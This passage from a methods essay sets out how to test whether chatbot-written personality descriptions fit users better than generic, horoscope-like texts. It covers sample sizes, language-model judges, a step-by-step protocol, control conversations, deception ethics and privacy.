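The test succeeds only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the advantage lies within the chosen limits. With 90 readers and the same standard deviation of 1.0, the interval would be about 0.35 points wide, so it would fit within limits of ±0.2 only if the measured advantage were almost exactly zero. If the true advantage is zero, an 80% chance of success requires about 215 readers with limits of ±0.2 and about 860 with limits of ±0.1. Critics who want to show that chatbot descriptions are as generic as horoscopes therefore need large studies just as much as developers do. The limits also have to be fixed before anyone sees the data, because they could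 otherwise be widened to fit any result.

### Friends and behaviour

All of the methods so far treat users as the authority on themselves, which is a problem if a chatbot has learned a user's self-image and repeats it. Jiwa and colleagues found that online daters largely came across the way they wanted to, and that the impressions they gave did not reflect how they actually rated themselves. People who talk to a chatbot have less reason to shape how they come across, but they still choose what to type.

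Asking friends and relatives is the most practical check. Tissera and colleagues asked students for the contact details of three people close to them, then averaged those people's ratings with the students' own to get a better standard for judging accuracy. An evaluator could do the same, or show friends the line-up of four descriptions and ask which one is about the person they know. Friends have less at stake in a flattering description, but they will recognize a job or a pet just as easily, so the evaluator has to remove biographical details first. Friends also judge some traits better than others. Borkenau and Leising note that people agree more about how talkative someone is than about how much they brood, and a chatbot may well describe traits like brooding.

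Measuring behaviour can settle disagreements about personality that opinions can't. In the workplace study by Shang and colleagues, one participant decided after seeing the evidence that "the AI was right" and that they had underestimated how much they talked. Other participants had rated an ideal version of themselves. In 24% of the evaluations, participants finally chose a score between their own and the AI's. The evidence may have corrected their self-image, or the AI's confident tone may have led them to abandon a sound opinion. For talkativeness, someone could check by counting the minutes each person spoke in meetings. Most traits can't be counted this way, and Borkenau and Leising acknowledge that objective measures of many traits at once are hard to get.

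The evaluator should collect friends' ratings and users' own questionnaire answers before anyone sees the chatbot's description, since reading it could change their answers.

### Language models as raters

Recruiting hundreds of readers is expensive, so researchers may have a language model do the rating instead. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) found that of the 31 papers on personalization at one major conference in 2025, 17 used language models as judges and only two ran studies with real end users.

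Balepur and colleagues then tested whether such judges can predict what users think. They built a research assistant that infers a profile of a scientist's interests from papers the scientist selects, and interviewed 21 users about its profiles, suggestions and reports. The language models never predicted users' satisfaction better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. They also missed problems that users noticed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. Judges seem unlikely to do better on personality, because the evidence for research interests is at least written down in papers.

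A judge can also be subject to the Forer effect. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated how personalized the responses were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose from 1.90 for ordinary responses to 8.89, even though the same judge rated their overall quality lower. A warm tone alone raised the average to 3.92. The judge had no information about the user either, so it could only go by how personal the text sounded. When the judge was given a randomly chosen list of user attributes to compare the text with, pretending to know the user still raised the average, but only from 4.87 to 5.48.

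This weakness varies between judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) examined responses that mention a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open-weight models gave these responses higher scores, and one Claude model gave them lower scores. The mention barely affected scores from GPT-5.4 and human annotators. Switching judges could therefore change which text wins.

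Spohn and colleagues' remedy uses the same logic as a swapped description. They invent users with random preferences, so any style is as likely to please a user as to annoy one. A response that ignores the user then has an expected score exactly in the middle of the scale, however biased the judge is. In their test, the four sets of responses that used no information about users scored between 5.40 and 5.52, against a midpoint of 5.5. This works for style because researchers can choose an invented user's preferences, but they can't choose a real user's personality.

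Giving the judge a detailed profile of the user and asking it to answer as that person would doesn't solve the problem either. In Ahn and colleagues' first dataset, a full profile explained 4.4% of the individual variation, compared with 2.2% for basic demographics, and none of the other models or prompts did better. Training models on people's earlier answers made them worse at predicting how individuals respond to particular questions. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but someone would have to show this with real users first.

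Models are more useful for estimating averages. In the same dataset, the model's average answer to each question correlated 0.77 with people's average answer. An evaluator could use a model to sort several hundred candidate statements by likely base rate, then pay people to rate only the most promising. The final base rates should still come from people, because the model's averages differed from theirs by a mean of 8.6 points out of 100.

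## Running the test on a deployed chatbot

Forer used the same printed sketch for everyone, but a deployed chatbot writes a new description each time someone asks, draws on what that person has told it, and revises the text when they object. Evaluators therefore have to decide which description to test and when to test it.

### What a live product changes

Users supply much of the material that a chatbot repeats to them, and they can correct its mistakes. Suppose a description makes ten claims and six are right. The user corrects the other four, the chatbot repeats the corrections, and all ten are now right. The user's rating may rise sharply even though the chatbot has inferred nothing new.

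Users also differ in how much history they have with a chatbot. Dash and colleagues studied 80 people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of active use, but found saved memories for only 65 of them. An evaluator should therefore record each user's conversation count and memory count separately.

In ordinary use, people choose when to ask a chatbot about their personality. A sentence about trust may mean a lot to someone just after a break-up but very little to the same person a month earlier. One of the hits in *Divination by Prompt* was a model's mention of a childhood change of school. Someone who asks while thinking about their childhood is more likely to notice such a match.

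The same request can also produce different descriptions. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues explain that this can happen even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness, because of how the hardware works. Some newer models don't let researchers set the temperature at all. If one user's ratings vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five descriptions will score about 0.6 points above that user's average. Users who regenerate the description until they like it and then post it are therefore showing others an unusually good one.

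Companies can also change a model without notice. The same model may behave differently in the app and through the API, the interface that programmers use, because the hidden instructions, safety filters and memory can differ. An evaluator can often request a dated version through the API, but that isn't quite the product people use, and the app may change halfway through the study. For single descriptions, the evaluator can solve this by generating all the texts within a day or two and collecting the ratings later.

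### A protocol for single descriptions

A single description is the chatbot's answer to one request, with no follow-up. The evaluator can test it in ten steps.

1. Preregister the study. Before collecting data, publish the exact request, the main comparison, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the smallest own-text advantage that would matter. Decide in advance what to do if the company updates the model.
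2. Fix and record the model version and settings. Note the dates, whether the requests went through the app or the API, any custom instructions and whether memory was on. Send a few identical requests from test accounts every day, since a sudden change in the answers may reveal an update.
3. Sample users by length of history, for example equal numbers with less than a month, one to twelve months and more than a year. Invite people at random instead of advertising for those who enjoy such descriptions, and count the refusals.
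4. Collect trait measures beforehand. Users should complete the questionnaire outside the chatbot so that their answers don't enter its memory, and friends should give their ratings at this stage too.
5. Generate several descriptions per user, each in a separate chat. Use all of them or a random selection, never the best. Record their order, because each request may become part of the history that the next one draws on.
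6. Build the controls, which are generic descriptions from the same model version and swapped descriptions without biographical details. Swap only between users with similar lengths of history, since a long history may produce a longer and more specific text.
7. Blind and randomize. Readers shouldn't know which text is which, and neither should the person who removes the biographical details. Randomize the order of the texts and the day on which each reader receives them. The analyst should work with coded labels until the main analysis is finished.
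8. Collect the ratings, with the same question and scale for every text. Readers should finish before they discuss the texts with anyone, including the chatbot.
9. Repeat after a delay of perhaps four weeks. Half of the users rate the same texts again, which shows whether their enthusiasm lasts. The other half rate new ones, which shows whether the chatbot describes them consistently.
10. Debrief everyone, including people who dropped out. Tell them which texts were theirs and let them withdraw their data. This has to follow the second round of ratings, because learning how a study worked can change how people judge the texts.

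Outside researchers can do most of this without the company's help. Dash and colleagues obtained chat histories from participants who had requested their data under European data protection law.

Having each reader rate several descriptions also reduces the number of readers needed. The estimate of 90 readers for an own-text advantage of 0.3 assumed a standard deviation of 1.0. That could come from lasting differences between readers, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and noise of 0.8 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1.0²). In that case, if each reader rates three descriptions of themselves and three of other people, the standard deviation falls to √(0.6² + 0.8²/3) = 0.76, and about 52 readers are enough. But each reader has to read six texts, and some will get bored.

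An evaluator who also wants to know whether a longer history makes descriptions more accurate can generate two descriptions of the same long-standing user, one with their full history and one with memory turned off. Comparing new users with long-standing ones won't settle the question, because people who keep using a chatbot differ from those who have just started.

### Controls for whole conversations

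A full conversation needs a separate test. After half an hour of talking, a user's rating reflects the chatbot's manner, what the user disclosed and any corrections, as well as the final description. The evaluator can still swap final descriptions between users, but not the conversations, because a stranger who reads a transcript hasn't taken part in the conversation.

The control therefore has to be another convincing conversation. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* describes the same requirement for fake medical devices, which patients must be able to mistake for the real treatment. Users would immediately notice if a chatbot ignored what they typed. The control should use the same model, tone and number of turns as the deployed chatbot. It can answer questions and repeat what users say, but its statements about users' character should come from a generic list that the evaluator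 wrote in advance.

For example, a user may mention a quarrel with their sister. The real chatbot might infer from how they tell the story that they avoid conflict until they lose their temper. The control chatbot would express sympathy about the quarrel, then tell them that they don't always show how much they care about other people. If users feel equally well understood by both, the real chatbot's inferences have not raised its ratings.

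In a second control, the evaluator gives the chatbot another user's profile. Each profile is reduced to traits and habits, because a question about a dog the user doesn't own would reveal the swap. One group of users then talks to a chatbot that has their own profile, while another group talks to one that has somebody else's. The instructions are otherwise identical, so any difference in average ratings comes from whose profile the chatbot had.

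Neither control fully separates what the chatbot inferred from what it repeated. The chatbot should therefore write one description before the user types anything and another at the end of the conversation. Users then rate both, along with a plain summary of what they said about themselves. If the summary scores as high as the final description, the chatbot may only have repeated what users told it. The evaluator can also count only the correct claims in the transcript that the chatbot made before the user revealed the answer.

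### Five days with a personalized chatbot

The largest relevant experiment with a whole-conversation baseline comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked people to discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The September 2026 study analysed 992 participants in three randomly assigned groups:

- The control group's chatbot kept no information between sessions.
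- The memory group's chatbot received a summary of the participant's earlier sessions.
- The survey group's chatbot received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life, values and personality.

All three groups had filled in the questionnaire, so knowing how much they had revealed can't explain differences between them.

Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure. In the control group, closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. Closeness didn't rise significantly faster in the other groups, and the three groups' averages were within 0.06 points of one another. Participants also found the chatbot increasingly competent and useful whether or not it was personalized. The topic changed each day, which may account for some of the rise.

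An evaluator who compared users' impressions before and after a week could therefore find an improvement even if the chatbot had learned nothing. The control group has to use a non-personalized chatbot for the same number of sessions. Measuring how impressions develop takes more than one session, and even a five-day study can't show what happens after months. Longer studies also lose participants. About 10% of those who completed the first session didn't complete all five, so a study that needs 90 people at the end of a week should start with about 100.

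Participants did notice the personalization. They rated the chatbot on four statements, including whether it "seemed to know me well" and whether its responses were generic. On a seven-point scale, the memory group's combined score was 0.80 points higher than the control group's, and the survey group's was 0.94 points higher.

These differences don't show how much the chatbot's information about users contributed, because the groups' instructions also differed. The personalized chatbots had long instructions to tailor their responses and avoid generic ones. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, yet its users were already less willing than the control group to act on its advice, by 0.34 points out of seven. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain this. They also suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon,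 but this fits the survey group better. A fourth group with the same instructions and somebody else's profile would have shown how much of the feeling of being known came from the information itself.

The experiment also shows why evaluators should save the conversations. Self-disclosure increased faster in the memory group, although those participants didn't report more intimate conversations. A chatbot with memory may therefore write better descriptions partly because its users tell it more. That would be a real advantage, but evaluators should distinguish it from better inference.

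The study doesn't show whether chatbots can infer character, because no participant rated a description of their personality and the researchers told the chatbots not to speculate beyond the information they had. It does provide evidence about baselines and study length.

### Messages adapted to personality

People may not notice personalization in one message but still form a better impression over many. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (February 2026), Hofer, Haag and colleagues looked for this pattern in messages that encourage exercise. Ninety people each recalled five moments from the past week. For each moment, eight versions of a system based on ChatGPT-4o decided whether to send a message and, if so, wrote one. Only four of the versions had the participant's Big Five scores. Participants rated the resulting 2,345 messages.

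Participants rated messages written with the personality scores no better than the others. However, those who had received a larger share of these messages gave higher ratings overall, and found the messages more personalized, appropriate and professional. Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport builds through repeated contact.

The evidence for this is weak. The share of personality-adapted messages ranged only from 40% to 57%, or about 10 to 15 messages for someone who received the average of 26. The researchers didn't assign the shares at random, so some participants may have been more generous and happened to receive slightly more of the adapted messages. Everyone also rated the messages in one sitting, so the researchers couldn't observe rapport building over time.

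Chance could also plausibly explain why most ratings of message quality were about 0.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, at the top of the range than at the bottom. Differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation, which implies that participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even with 22 people at each end, a gap of 0.4 would be only about one standard error. The published margins of error are much narrower, which is hard to reconcile with such large differences between people.

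The study still gives evaluators a good reason to measure single descriptions and overall impressions separately. They could test whether impressions build up by randomly assigning users to receive personalized text in none, half or all of their sessions over several weeks. Every group needs the same number of sessions, because exposure alone can improve impressions.

### Deception and its alternatives

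Showing readers a generic or swapped description as their own deceives them. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study placebos. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) discusses a design with four groups, in which people receive either a drug or a placebo and are told that it is one or the other. Two of the groups are told something false. An evaluator who pairs each kind of description with each label also misinforms two groups.

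Miller and colleagues quote the American Psychological Association (APA) rule that psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists must not conceal a risk of pain or severe distress, and they must explain the deception by the end of data collection. The APA has been revising its code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* lists an August 2026 session on the draft, so evaluators should check the current wording.

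Under this rule it is hard to justify deceiving participants just to measure the own-text advantage, because the evaluator can tell everyone that some texts are about them and others aren't, without revealing which. Researchers in an ordinary drug trial likewise withhold who gets the placebo but don't lie about it. Akbulut and colleagues similarly told participants that their chatbot "may or may not have had some information about you."

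The label effect is harder to measure without deceiving users, but evaluators can vary the odds that a text is about the reader. They could truthfully tell one group that each text has a 90% chance of being about them, and tell another group that the chance is 10%. If both groups rate the same generic texts, the difference between their ratings shows how much the expectation matters. This difference will probably be smaller than the full label effect. The method also needs many readers, because only a tenth of the first group's texts can be generic. If each person in that group reads five texts, the evaluator needs 100 people to get 50 ratings of generic ones.

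If deception is still necessary, Miller and colleagues recommend asking people in advance for permission to mislead them, which they call authorized deception. The consent form tells people that the researchers have misdescribed part of the study and will explain it at the end. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests a narrower version that states what the deception is about. For a chatbot study, the form could say that the researchers may mislead participants only about whom a text describes.

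A warning this specific might make readers suspicious and lower their ratings. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers warned half of 68 psychology students that they might be misinformed, and found no difference in the results. But a study of that size can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations, and psychology students may expect deception anyway. Evaluators could warn a random half of their readers and compare the two groups' ratings.

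Independent researchers should run this part of the study, rather than the company that operates the chatbot. Miller and colleagues object most strongly to doctors who deceive their own patients, because the patients have reason to trust them. A company that gives its users false descriptions of themselves is in a similar position, especially if some of them rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The researchers should also remove cruel or alarming statements before users see them.

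### Showing one user's description to another

Swapping descriptions creates a privacy problem even when nobody is deceived, because a chatbot could include sensitive information from a user's saved memories in a description. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants. For 54%, the memories included at least one kind of information that European law treats as especially sensitive, such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

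Automatic screening isn't reliable enough to remove personal data. When Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify such data in memories, its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. A person should therefore check each text, and the user it describes should decide whether anyone else may see it.

A trained editor should remove identifying details before the user rates the description, so that the user and strangers rate the same text. After rating it, the user decides whether to release it. Some will refuse, probably those with the most revealing descriptions, so the released texts may be blander than the rest. The evaluator should calculate the own-text advantage only from texts that both the owner and a stranger have rated.

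If too few users agree, the evaluator has other options:

- A small group of paid volunteers can allow strangers to read their descriptions. The main estimate then comes only from their texts, and other users can serve as the strangers.
- Trained raters can read the descriptions under a confidentiality agreement and estimate each user's traits, so that no user sees another's text. This measures validity but not how accurate the descriptions seem to other users.
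- The model can write descriptions of invented people with similar ages and occupations. Nobody's privacy is at risk, but these texts may differ in style and detail from those based on real histories.

Consent forms should specify which of these methods the study uses and which companies' models will process the data. The editor should also remove information in the chat histories about friends, partners and colleagues who haven't agreed to take part.

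### What to publish and what to conclude

The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues is a good starting point for reporting. Each of its 14 items received more than two-thirds of the votes from a panel of 80 experts. The items include the exact model version, how the researchers accessed it, its settings and memory, the full prompts, the handling of personal data, and competing interests. Conversation transcripts are optional, which is sensible here because they could identify users.

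A study of personality descriptions should also publish:

- the generic descriptions in full, with the base rate and favourability of each statement
- the average and distribution of ratings for each kind of text, not just for users' own descriptions
- the own-text advantage with its confidence interval, both overall and by length of history
- how many people the researchers invited, how many dropped out, and how many descriptions they generated and discarded
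- any sign that the model changed during the study
- what participants believed about each text, and how the researchers debriefed them

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology (2025)* recommends that independent teams repeat the same evaluation on other models and later versions. It also recommends distinguishing a model's behavior from the ability researchers infer from that behavior. The table below shows which claims each kind of evidence supports.

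| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A high average accuracy rating | Users think the descriptions fit them | Whether a generic description would score as high |
| Higher ratings than a generic description with the same label | Users find the chatbot's descriptions more accurate than that generic text | Whether this comes from insight into character or from familiar details |
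| An own-text advantage after removal of biographical details | The descriptions fit their owners better than they fit other users | Whether the chatbot inferred anything or repeated what users had typed |
| Agreement with earlier questionnaires and friends' ratings on traits that users hadn't described to the chatbot | The chatbot can infer those traits, with the accuracy measured | Whether this holds for other users and model versions |
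| The same results with new users, after a delay and on a later version | The finding isn't limited to one sample or version | Whether it will hold for versions nobody has tested |
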